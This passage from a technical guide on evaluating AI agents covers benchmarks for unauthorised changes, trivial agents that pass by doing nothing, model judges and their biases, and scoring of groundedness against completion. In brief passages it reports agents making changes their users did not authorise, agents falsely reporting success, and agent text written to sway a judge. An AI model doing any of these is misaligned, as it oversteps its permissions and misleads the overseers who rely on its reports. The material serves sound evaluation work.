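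The check for unauthorised changes still distinguished between models that met the goal at nearly the same rate. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorised changes in 7.5%.

People do not always agree about what a request authorises. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes. A majority reached a clear verdict on 78, and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. Some companies might welcome the comment on the support ticket, so each should write its own list. An agent could avoid unwanted changes by asking a question every time, so SABENCH also counts needless questions on clear tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes but asked the most needless questions.

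SABENCH reconstructs the final state from the log of successful changes, while Khurdi compares two copies of the database. Comparing copies can miss a change the agent made and then reversed, and a log can miss effects the tool did not record. An important evaluation should therefore use both methods.

Unwanted changes may also occur in only some runs. In Khurdi's approval task, Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a test with one run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a test with ten runs would still miss it 18% of the time.

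### Testing an agent that does nothing

An agent that does nothing can pass tasks that call for no change. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in the original τ-bench when they audited ten agent benchmarks in 2025. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules did not allow the customer to change, and an agent passed these tasks if the records were unchanged.

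| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Prints the whole database | 40% | 9.6% |

The agent that returned nothing outscored one built on GPT-4o, which completed 35% of the airline tasks. The agent that returned nothing also has the same pass^k for any k, because it passes the same tasks every time. An agent that printed the whole database scored slightly higher because some tasks were graded only on whether the reply contained a particular piece of text.

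Without its checks on the explanation and handover, the double-charge test in the customer support section would have the same flaw, and an agent that did nothing would score 80%.

The audit recommends publishing the scores of trivial agents alongside the real results. An evaluator should run at least one that does nothing, one that prints everything it can read and one that always asks a question. Separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that do not are also useful, because a high score on the second group may only show that the agent rarely acts.

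τ-bench was not unusual. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in their tasks, seven had checks that did not reliably show success, and none met every criterion for reporting results. WebArena, a test of agents on websites, used a model judge that accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

### One name for different measures

Software for monitoring agents often includes a metric called "task completion", but different tools base it on very different evidence. Cloudera's *Metrics Reference Glossary* defines it as a pass-or-fail check based only on the status code of the last step. The code shows only whether that step ran without an error, so an agent can pass without doing what the user wanted.

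DeepEval's *Task Completion* describes a metric that uses a language model instead. The model reads the record of the run, extracts the user's task and the outcome, and scores how well they match. By default, a score of 0.5 out of 1 passes. The metric is easy to set up because it requires no reference outcome, but the model judges only what the record of the run contains.

The table shows how the two metrics and a state check would probably treat four outcomes of the double-charge case.

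| What happens | Cloudera's metric | DeepEval's metric | State check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent explains the refund policy and makes no refund | Pass | Probably a low score | Fail |
| The agent refunds the wrong order and reports success | Pass | Depends on whether the model notices | Fail |
| The agent makes the right refund, but sending the reply causes an error | Fail | Depends on how the model treats the missing reply | Pass |
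| The agent rightly refuses a second refund | Pass | Depends on whether the model knows the policy | Pass |

DeepEval also infers the task from the run unless the evaluator supplies it. If the agent spent the whole run on a related request, DeepEval could infer that request as the task and give a high score. Supplying the task from the user's original message reduces this risk.

The same runs could also receive different scores under the same metric name if the settings differ. DeepEval's metric can use an ordinary language model, a specialised judge called Jev, or both. When it uses only Jev, it averages Jev's answers to three questions, giving double weight to whether the agent fully accomplished the task. Anyone comparing completion rates from two products should first score the same set of runs with both products, including some runs whose final records they have checked.

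## Grading with rubrics and model judges

A program can check that a refund is $84, but not whether a memo answers the board's question about the premium price. Experts could grade every criterion that needs judgement, but a long rubric takes them hours, so evaluators usually have a model judge do most of the grading and experts check a sample.

### The procedure

1. Choose the judge's evidence. For the revenue memo, the judge needs the board's question, the memo, the spreadsheet and the company's records, all as read-only copies. It does not need the name of the model that wrote the memo. It should not see the agent's announcement of success either, unless a criterion concerns that message.

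2. Ask for a separate verdict on each criterion, with the evidence for it. In the Odysseys web-browsing tests, separate verdicts agreed with human ratings much better than one overall verdict did. One session can still cover several criteria, so that the judge opens each file only once.

3. Let the judge answer "cannot tell", and send those cases to a person. If the contract records are missing, a forced verdict on the cause of the lost sales would be a guess.

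4. Have two experts label a sample independently, and a third person settle their disagreements. The experts should not see the judge's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed them, which the paper acknowledges pulls the labels towards the judge. If failures are rare, the experts should keep labelling until the sample contains several dozen.

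5. Measure how often the judge agrees with the experts, how often it passes bad work and how often it fails good work.

6. Repeat the last two steps when the judge or the system changes. When Dücker and colleagues switched their judge from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1-Sol, its overall score did not change by a statistically clear amount. But over 2,464 criteria it wrongly passed 92 fewer and wrongly failed 155 more.

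The rubric also needs a criterion for each important kind of fault, and a failed criterion must have a consequence. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's judge scored only whether it understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation and filed 113 of them under brand tone. All 220 conversations passed the release check because it ignored the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

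### Why accuracy misleads when most outputs pass

Suppose experts have labelled 900 support replies as good and 100 as bad. One judge passes every reply. Another passes 855 of the good replies and fails 70 of the bad ones.

| | Passes everything | Tells good from bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 92.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of good replies it passes) | 100% | 95% |
| Specificity (share of bad replies it fails) | 0% | 70% |
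| Agreement beyond chance (κ) | 0 | 0.61 |
| F1 for finding bad replies | 0 | 0.65 |

The first judge is useless, but its accuracy is only 2.5 points lower. An evaluator can detect the problem with the κ statistic, which corrects for the 90% agreement expected by chance here. F1 also works if the evaluator treats bad replies as the positive class. Precision is then the share of the judge's fails that are correct, and recall is the share of bad replies that it fails.

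Both κ and F1 depend on the share of outputs that are bad, so they are hard to compare between test sets. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on that share, and they show which kind of mistake the judge makes. A company that uses the judge to block bad replies needs high specificity, while one that rewrites every failed reply by hand also needs high sensitivity.

### BankerVerifierBench

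Dücker and colleagues built BankerVerifierBench to test judges on analyst work. They took 24 of the 100 BankerToolBench tasks and one agent attempt at each, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5. Two investment bankers marked each of the 2,464 rubric criteria as met or unmet, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of criteria (κ = 0.82). In the final labels, 66.3% of criteria are met, so a judge that always answers "met" is 66.3% accurate. The researchers therefore report F1 for finding unmet criteria.

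They also had a language model describe what a judge must do to check each criterion, and grouped the descriptions into nine capabilities. The table gives each capability's share of the criteria and the error rates of two judges. Gandalf, the researchers' judge, can open the files, while AutoRubric reads only the transcript of the agent's work, including its tool calls.

| What the judge must do | Share of criteria | Gandalf's errors | AutoRubric's errors |
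|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure | 21.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Inspect layout and style | 16.5% | 16.1% | 17.0% |
| Compare a value with its source | 16.2% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Confirm that required sections and files exist | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 9.2% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Check labels and titles | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Check disclosures and written arguments | 5.2% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
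| Check dates and the order of periods | 5.0% | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| Check accounting conventions | 4.6% | 10.9% | 16.2% |

Gandalf is an agent that works on a copy of the finished files, with the same software and data tools as the agent it grades. For each criterion, it decides which files to open and what to calculate. The researchers compared it with three existing judges on the banking tasks and 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as booking appointments and sending messages. All four judges used Gemini 3 Flash.

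| Judge | How it gets evidence | Errors, banking | Cost, banking | Errors, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Opens files and runs checks as needed | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | Reads the transcript | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Finds and reads files in a fixed series of steps | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% |

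On the banking tasks, Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 and Archipelago's was 0.852, a difference within the margin of error. Gandalf cost about a fifth as much, however. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, Gandalf was also clearly more accurate (0.892 against 0.765) and cost a third as much.

### Why opening the files helps

Some evidence exists only in the finished work. A transcript may include the program that built a spreadsheet, but a judge reading the transcript has to work out what the program produced. A judge that opens the spreadsheet can check whether a cell holds a formula or a typed number. This probably explains why AutoRubric made more mistakes than Gandalf on recalculation and accounting.

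Extracted text also loses information. Archipelago did nearly as well as Gandalf on the banking files but much worse on the assistant tasks. Many criteria for these tasks depended on changes outside any document, such as the agent sending a message. AutoRubric did better there because its transcript recorded the tool calls.

A judge that opens files can also be cheaper. AutoRubric resends the whole transcript for every criterion, which cost $189 for a single task with GPT-5.4, so the researchers stopped that test. Gandalf can grade many criteria in one session. In a separate comparison, its F1 was 0.858 with 64 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with four, while the cost rose from $9.87 with 64 to $71.85 with four.

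These benefits do not seem specific to Gandalf. RewardKit, a judge that another team developed at about the same time, also opens files as needed. With three of four models, its F1 was statistically indistinguishable from Gandalf's, and with the fourth it was 0.012 lower. It cost 24% to 44% less. Giving Gandalf written banking guidance or access to the data tools did not measurably change its F1, perhaps because many criteria already stated the expected value. The study has only one attempt per task, so it does not show how the judges would handle a different agent's mistakes.

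### Checking the evidence before the verdict

A judge with access to the right file can still misread it. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tried to prevent this with a judge called Sauron, which works in three stages:

1. An investigator, which is a language model, searches the final records and the transcript in small portions. It proposes claims and gives the exact location of the evidence for each.
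2. A separate checker retrieves the evidence from that location. A program compares exact values, and a model that receives only the claim and the cited passage checks interpretations.
3. The investigator proposes a verdict, which Sauron accepts only if the verified claims support it.

In one example, an agent saved a report on a user's spending, and a criterion required the report's Amazon total to match the account data. The report gave $1,147, but the transcript showed that the agent had retrieved $1,832.48. Sauron had to check both the report and the transcript to find the mismatch.

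The researchers tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant runs with 2,586 criteria that people had graded. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, and cost 23% less. Part of this lead is because Gandalf did not receive the transcript. The gap was wider on criteria about how the agent had worked, where Sauron scored 0.97 and Gandalf scored 0.90.

In a second test, some judges also received the transcript. The researchers took 637 runs and planted faults such as invented claims and changes that never reached the records. They paired each faulty run with a clean version.

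| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| AutoRubric, with the transcript | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the transcript | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, without the transcript | 52% | 43% |

Gandalf did much better with access to the transcript. It still did badly when an agent's action had silently failed to change the records, because finding that fault requires comparing the transcript with the records.

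Checking claims separately helped Sauron less than access to the transcript did. Removing the transcript lowered F1 by 0.15, while turning off the claim checks lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore give the judge both sources first, and add claim checks where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. All the runs in these two tests came from one agent, Opus 4.8. Text that an agent writes to influence the judge could also still mislead Sauron.

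Sauron also has no "cannot tell" verdict. If it cannot settle a criterion, it marks that criterion as unmet and adds a note for human reviewers. In an evaluation, that rule would count missing records as the agent's failures unless someone read the notes.

### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true pass rate from the observed one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation.

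The outputs that a judge passes are of two kinds: good ones that it passes rightly and bad ones that it passes by mistake. So:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and therefore:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

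Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 70% of outputs. The true share of good outputs is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40/0.65, or about 61.5%. As a check, 1,000 outputs would include about 615 good ones and 385 bad ones. The judge would pass about 585 of the good ones and 115 of the bad ones, or 700 in total.

The raw rate can also be too low. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 85.7% of outputs are good. The raw rate is too high when the share of good outputs is below that point and too low when it is above. In the earlier example, 90% of the replies were good, but the judge passed only 88.5%.

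The corrected figure is also uncertain because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimates. If they are estimated from 100 good and 100 bad outputs, and the judge has graded 1,000 others, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. Ignoring the judge's errors would give a margin of about 3 points around 70%, which would exclude the true rate.

If the experts had instead graded 200 randomly chosen outputs themselves, the margin would have been about 7 points. The judge therefore makes this estimate slightly less precise for the same amount of expert work. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. None of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than using all the human labels to make the estimate directly. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on an easier benchmark. A weak judge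 may still be worth using if the evaluator needs a verdict on every output or can apply the same error rates to later tests.

The correction can fail in several ways:

- *The judge is close to guessing.* If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. If they add up to slightly more, a small error in either one changes the result greatly.
- *The sample contains too few failures.* In one part of *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.
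- *The judge passes everything.* With an observed rate of 100%, the formula gives 108% for the judge in the example. The ordering agent's release check passed all 100 conversations in one batch in which Zhang and colleagues confirmed 23 defects, and no formula could recover the true rate from that result.
- *The judge's error rates differ between systems.* An evaluator who measures them on one system and applies them to another can get a badly wrong answer.

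*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of the last problem. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49, so the correction made the comparison worse and still looked precise. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers but noticeably better on Qwen's.

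Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the experts' labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference between them at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with their uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when these rates differ between systems.

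Even when the correction works, it corrects only the average and does not show which replies the judge graded wrongly, so it cannot make the judge reliable enough to decide individual cases.

### Known biases

Judges can favour features of an answer that are unrelated to the task. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, asked five models to pick the better answer from pairs with the same content. In the table, a score of 1 means that the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer, −1 that it always chose the other, and 0 that it had no overall preference.

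| Judge | Longer answer | Answer with headings and lists |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting mattered more than length for four of the five judges. Two people who compared 30 of the formatted pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average, so most of the judges' preference was probably bias. When the shorter answer was incomplete, the judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. The order of the answers, which strongly affected older judges, made almost no difference. The five judges are no longer current models, and judges may behave differently when they grade one answer against a rubric.

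Confident wording also raises scores, which fits the finding that judges often accept an agent's false report of success. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in a more confident and a more hesitant style without changing their content. The six models that reviewed the papers consistently favoured the confident versions. The hesitant versions scored somewhat lower on an automatic test of factual consistency with the originals, so the rewriting may have weakened a few claims. Simpler language with a narrower vocabulary had a much smaller effect, which varied by model.

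A third bias is towards the judge's own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas", so they knew when an answer had failed. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the answer was their own. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, and after adjusting for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did. The Llama judges did not show the bias there.

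Hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers. A judge from a different developer is a better choice when an evaluation compares systems. A panel of judges from several developers reduced the bias in Pombal and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate it.

Judges also differ in what they grade well. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained programs to predict when each of ten judges would agree with human experts, separately for groundedness, relevance and completeness. Using these predictions to choose the most reliable judges for each text gave scores closer to the experts' than using any one judge or the same panel every time. An evaluator who has validated a judge on groundedness therefore still has to validate it on completion.

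An evaluator can test a judge for bias directly by changing only the style of outputs with known labels. If a failing memo passes after someone makes it longer or more confident in tone without adding information, the evaluator should tighten the criterion or replace the judge.

### When experts disagree

Errors in the experts' labels limit how good a judge can appear. If two experts each make mistakes on 4% of criteria, independently, they will agree about 92% of the time, as the bankers did. A perfect judge would agree with each expert only 96% of the time. Having a third person settle disagreements raises this limit but does not remove it, because both experts can make the same mistake.

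Gandalf is already near that limit on the banking tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, it matched 90.8% of the final labels. The κ calculated from its counts of right and wrong verdicts is about 0.79, compared with 0.82 between the bankers. On EverydayBench, the judge also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. At this level, small differences between judges may reflect whose interpretation of a criterion each judge's verdicts match.

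Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron and the human graders disagreed. In 62 of them, the dispute was over how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. Most often, Sauron failed an output because of the criterion's literal wording or a single clause, while the human graders considered the criterion satisfied overall.

Clearer criteria could settle disputes like these, but better models would not. Suppose the memo recommends delaying any decision on the premium price until the late deliveries stop. One expert might accept that as an answer to the board, while another might insist on a yes or no. The evaluator should ask the board which it needs, rewrite the criterion and grade the sample again. If the experts still disagree because they value different things, the evaluator should report both pass rates, since averaging them would hide the disagreement.

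## Reporting completion and groundedness together

After judging every answer for both groundedness and completion, an evaluator must decide how to report the results. Suppose an assistant handles 200 requests, all of them possible, so it is never justified in leaving one incomplete. An answer counts as grounded if the sources support every claim in it.

| | Completed | Not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
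| Grounded | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Not grounded | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Of the 200 answers, 180 (90%) are grounded and 130 (65%) complete the user's task. One in three grounded answers (60 of 180) doesn't complete the task, so someone who sees only the groundedness figure would probably overestimate how well the assistant works.

### Why the two totals are not enough

The joint rate, the share of answers that are both grounded and complete, is 120/200, or 60%. A reader who has only the two totals cannot work this out. If all 20 ungrounded answers had completed the task, only 110 of the 130 completed answers would be grounded, a joint rate of 55%. If none of the 20 had, all 130 would be grounded, a joint rate of 65%. With g for groundedness and c for completion, the limits are:

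g + c − 1 ≤ joint rate ≤ the smaller of g and c

(The lower limit is zero if g and c add up to less than 1.) In this example, the share of grounded answers that don't complete the user's task could be from 28% to 39%.

Multiplying the overall completion and groundedness rates gives an estimate that 58.5% of answers complete the task and are grounded, but this assumes that grounded answers complete the task as often as ungrounded ones. Here, 67% of grounded answers complete the task, compared with 50% of ungrounded ones.

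A larger sample would not narrow the range. With 20,000 requests and the same completion and groundedness rates, the joint rate could still be anywhere from 55% to 65%. The evaluator has to judge the same answers on both measures and publish all four counts. A company that checks groundedness on one week's answers and completion on another's cannot calculate the joint rate.

### Five ways to combine the measures

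| Method | Result for the 200 requests | What it rewards | What it hides | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 90% and 65% | Improvement on either measure | How often one answer does both | Finding and fixing faults, if the four counts are included |
| Groundedness, counted only if the task is complete | 60% | Well-supported answers that do the job | Whether a zero came from an evasive or an unsupported answer | Comparing groundedness without favouring evasion |
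| Completion, counted only if the answer is grounded | 60% | Finished work without invented claims | Finished work with one small error | Work that people rely on without checking |
| Penalty: +1 for both, −1 for completed but ungrounded, otherwise 0 | 55% | Leaving out doubtful claims | Successes that inventions have cancelled out | Tasks where a false answer is worse than none |
| Average with equal weights | 77.5% | Improvement on whichever measure is easier to raise | A serious weakness on one measure | A rough summary, beside the separate scores |

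Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools used separate categories, so readers could see that two products with similar hallucination rates differed greatly in how many questions they answered.

The two gates give the same result here because both verdicts are yes or no. They differ when the gated score has more than two values. Suppose a report earns 85 of 100 completion points, the pass mark is 80, and the sources support 19 of its 20 claims. A completion gate leaves the report's groundedness score at 95%, while a strict groundedness gate, which requires support for every claim, reduces its completion score from 85 to zero.

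FACTS Grounding applies a completion gate, disqualifying answers that don't address the request. A groundedness gate is better suited to writing a legal memo than to issuing a refund. If an agent refunds the right amount but wrongly promises the money within a day, a strict groundedness gate gives it the same score as an agent that refunded nothing. EverydayBench avoids this problem by lowering the score for an unsupported claim without failing the whole result.

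Some evaluators exclude answers that don't complete the task instead of scoring them zero. In the example, 120 of the 130 completed answers (92%) are grounded. An assistant could raise that percentage by completing only the easiest requests, so the evaluator should state how many answers the figure covers.

The weighted average is the least informative method because it depends only on the two totals. It would be 77.5% whether the joint rate was 55% or 65%. An assistant that gave grounded answers on 65% of tasks and completed 90% would also score 77.5%, although it would need very different fixes.

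The choice between an average and a penalty can also reverse a ranking. The same problem arises in AA-Omniscience, which tests what models know without sources and measures correctness instead of groundedness. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* gives early results for two models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly and gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 88% of the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 43% and 58%. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones put Gemini ahead, 13 to 10. Artificial Analysis's current index of overall model ability instead gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding wrong answers. Those weights would put Claude ahead, 43 to 40, on the same figures.

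### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A completion rate of 65% from 200 requests has a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.066

The true rate could therefore plausibly be from about 58% to 72%. The joint rate of 60% has a margin of 6.8 percentage points. These margins are valid only if the 200 requests are a random sample of what users ask, and they don't include errors by the judge.

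An evaluator can compare two systems more precisely by giving both the same requests, because a hard request is then hard for both. What matters is how often one system succeeds where the other fails. If only System B succeeds on b requests and only System A succeeds on a requests, out of n, then:

difference = (b − a) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + a − (b − a)² / n) / n

Suppose System A is the assistant above, and System B answers the same 200 requests.

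| | System A | System B | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 65% | 72% | 10 | 24 | +7 ± 5.6 points |
| Grounded | 90% | 80% | 30 | 10 | −10 ± 6.0 points |
| Both | 60% | 58% | 18 | 14 | −2 ± 5.5 points |

System B completes more tasks, but its answers are less often grounded, and the test cannot show which system more often completes the task with a grounded answer. If the evaluator had treated the results as two unrelated samples, the margin of error on the difference in completion would have been 9.1 points, and even System B's lead on completion would have been inconclusive.

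The ranking also depends on the scoring method. System B scores higher on completion alone, but System A scores higher on the average (77.5% against 76%) and on the penalty score (55% against 44%). An evaluator who chooses the method after seeing these figures can therefore choose which system ranks first.

### A penalty: the AI Consumer Index

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), from Mercor, combines a completion gate with a penalty. It has 400 private tasks, divided equally between shopping, food, gaming and do-it-yourself projects. Ten models with web search attempted each task eight times, and a model judge graded the responses as follows:

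1. The judge checks the "hurdle", a criterion that captures the user's main goal. Some tasks have two. A response that fails scores zero for the whole task.
2. The judge then checks each criterion against the content of the response. If the response does not meet the criterion, it scores 0.
3. If the response meets a criterion that needs no web source, it scores 1.
4. If the criterion does need a source, the judge checks the web pages that the model used or linked to. The response scores 1 if they support it and −1 if they don't.

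The task's score is the total divided by the number of criteria. *Introducing the AI Consumer Index* (Foody, 2025) explains that without the hurdle, a mostly irrelevant response could earn credit for recommending any item under $50.

In one task, the user wants two laptops that cost at most 800 Canadian dollars and can run a particular game. Eight of the nine criteria need a source. A response that meets all nine with full support scores 100%. If it invents the purchase links, it scores (8 − 1)/9, or 78%. If it leaves the links out, it scores 8/9, or 89%.

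The penalty therefore sets how sure a model should be before it makes a claim. If the chance that a source supports the claim is p, including it earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%. With a penalty of w points instead of one, the claim is worth including when:

p > w / (1 + w)

A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%. An evaluator can choose the penalty to match how sure a user would want the system to be.

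GPT-5.1 passed the most grounding checks (70.8%), and Gemini 3 Pro passed the fewest (38.0%). At Gemini 3 Pro's rate, each check lowers a model's score by 0.24 points on average. Gemini 3 Pro averaged −28% on the criteria for shopping prices and −54% on those for shopping links, so it would have scored higher on both if it had given no prices or links.

These pass rates cover only the criteria a response had already met, so they are not comparable with the 90% groundedness in the 200-request example. They also cover a different set of claims for each model. The judge ran 2,517 grounding checks on Claude Opus 4.1 and 4,209 on o3 Pro. The rubric sizes imply that about 4,900 were possible for each model, so Claude Opus 4.1 reached the grounding stage only about half the time.

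Much of the difference in groundedness does not show in the overall scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.7% overall, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 38.3%. But Gemini's pass rate on the grounding checks was 27.6 points below its pass rate on all criteria, while Claude's was 12.0 points above its own. The food and do-it-yourself tasks have no grounding checks, so half of the overall score does not measure groundedness. In shopping, where 74% of criteria need a source, Claude was slightly ahead, 29.5% to 28.1%, but the gap is well within the margin of error.

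GPT-5 had the highest overall score, at 56.1%, followed by o3 Pro at 55.2% and GPT-5.1 at 55.1%. The margins of error are a little over three points, so the three are effectively tied. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the index is not in *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor's list of the benchmarks it now runs. The results are therefore more useful as an example of penalty scoring than as a guide to current models.

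### A gate: Harvey LAB-AA

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes an example in which an agent reviews documents for a $458 million acquisition. The agent must find the contracts with clauses that apply when the company changes hands, assess the risk and write a memo for the deal team and the board. It must meet all 57 criteria in the rubric, which cover nine legal issues.

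Even 57 criteria cannot cover every false statement a memo might contain. Suppose the memo correctly reports that a supplier may end its contract after the sale, but adds that the supplier has waived this right, though no document supports this. The memo could meet every criterion, and the buyer might still rely on the false claim and fail to get a consent it needs.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks with between 44 and 90 criteria each. Version 1.1 adds a groundedness gate, because Harvey's studies found that hallucinations were a main factor in which of two otherwise comprehensive outputs lawyers preferred. The check has two stages:

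1. A model lists statements that contradict the source documents, cite content that isn't in them, or make specific claims about the matter without any basis in the record.
2. A second judge re-examines each item against the same documents. It keeps, dismisses or merges the item and rates its severity.

An error is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. Minor errors appear in the results but don't affect the score. The hallucination check doesn't cover citations to case law or statutes, so it measures whether the client's documents support the answer, not whether the legal analysis is correct.

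Three model judges apply the rubric. The main score is the share of judges that find every criterion met, averaged over all tasks, and tasks that fail the gate count as zero. The table gives selected results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* in early December 2026, with all models at their maximum effort setting.

| Model | Main score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
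|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of the 15 highest-ranked entries, but it averaged more than one material hallucination per task and ranked tenth. Astra for Law 6.2, which has a built-in legal search index, ranked first. The margin of error on its score is about 7 points because there were only 120 tasks, so its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may be due to chance.

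The published figures don't show how many tasks the hallucination gate set to zero. Muse Spark 1.3 failed to earn full credit on most tasks, but readers can't tell how many of those met every criterion but contained a hallucination. Artificial Analysis reports how scores would change if agents could miss one or two criteria. It could show the gate's effect in a similar way by also reporting the share of tasks that met every criterion before the hallucination check.

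Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) also uses Harvey's private tasks, but without a hallucination gate. Muse Wonder Full completed 23.33% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 16.25%, the reverse of their order on Harvey LAB-AA. The gate probably explains part of the reversal, but the judges and the agents' software also differ, and Vals AI warns that the two sets of results are not comparable.

An evaluation can also combine a gate with partial credit or separate scores. In AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, an agent that breaks a prohibition scores zero, and any other agent gets credit for the share of objectives it met. MLCR-AA, a test of question answering over long medical records, reports the share of answers that are both complete and accurate as its main score, along with separate rates for completeness and accuracy. The MLCR-AA format is better for most evaluations because it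 gives readers both the result that matters to the user and some indication of what went wrong.

### Whether completion already includes groundedness

A separate groundedness score may seem redundant. A legal memo with an invented fact is not finished work, so its success criteria should require support for every claim. Adding a groundedness score then counts each unsupported claim twice.

The rubrics for the Lisbon trip and the double charge include source checks, so one unsupported claim can lower the agent's score for both completion and groundedness. If the completion criteria for the 200 requests had also required support for every claim, the 10 completed but ungrounded answers would have failed on both measures. The same answers would then have had a completion rate of 60% instead of 65%, and an equal-weight average of 75% instead of 77.5%.

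The objection is therefore a good reason not to average the two scores. It also shows that a headline result doesn't need a separate groundedness score when completion requires full support. Every completed answer is then grounded, so the completion rate is also the share of answers that are both completed and grounded.

Recording completion and groundedness separately helps the team diagnose failures. The 60 grounded answers that did not complete the task may have left something out, addressed a related question or described an action instead of taking it. To fix these, the team might need to change the agent's instructions or give it permission to issue refunds. In the 10 answers that completed the task without full support, the model may have added facts from memory or cited the wrong page. The team might then need to restrict the model to its sources or check its citations before it replies.

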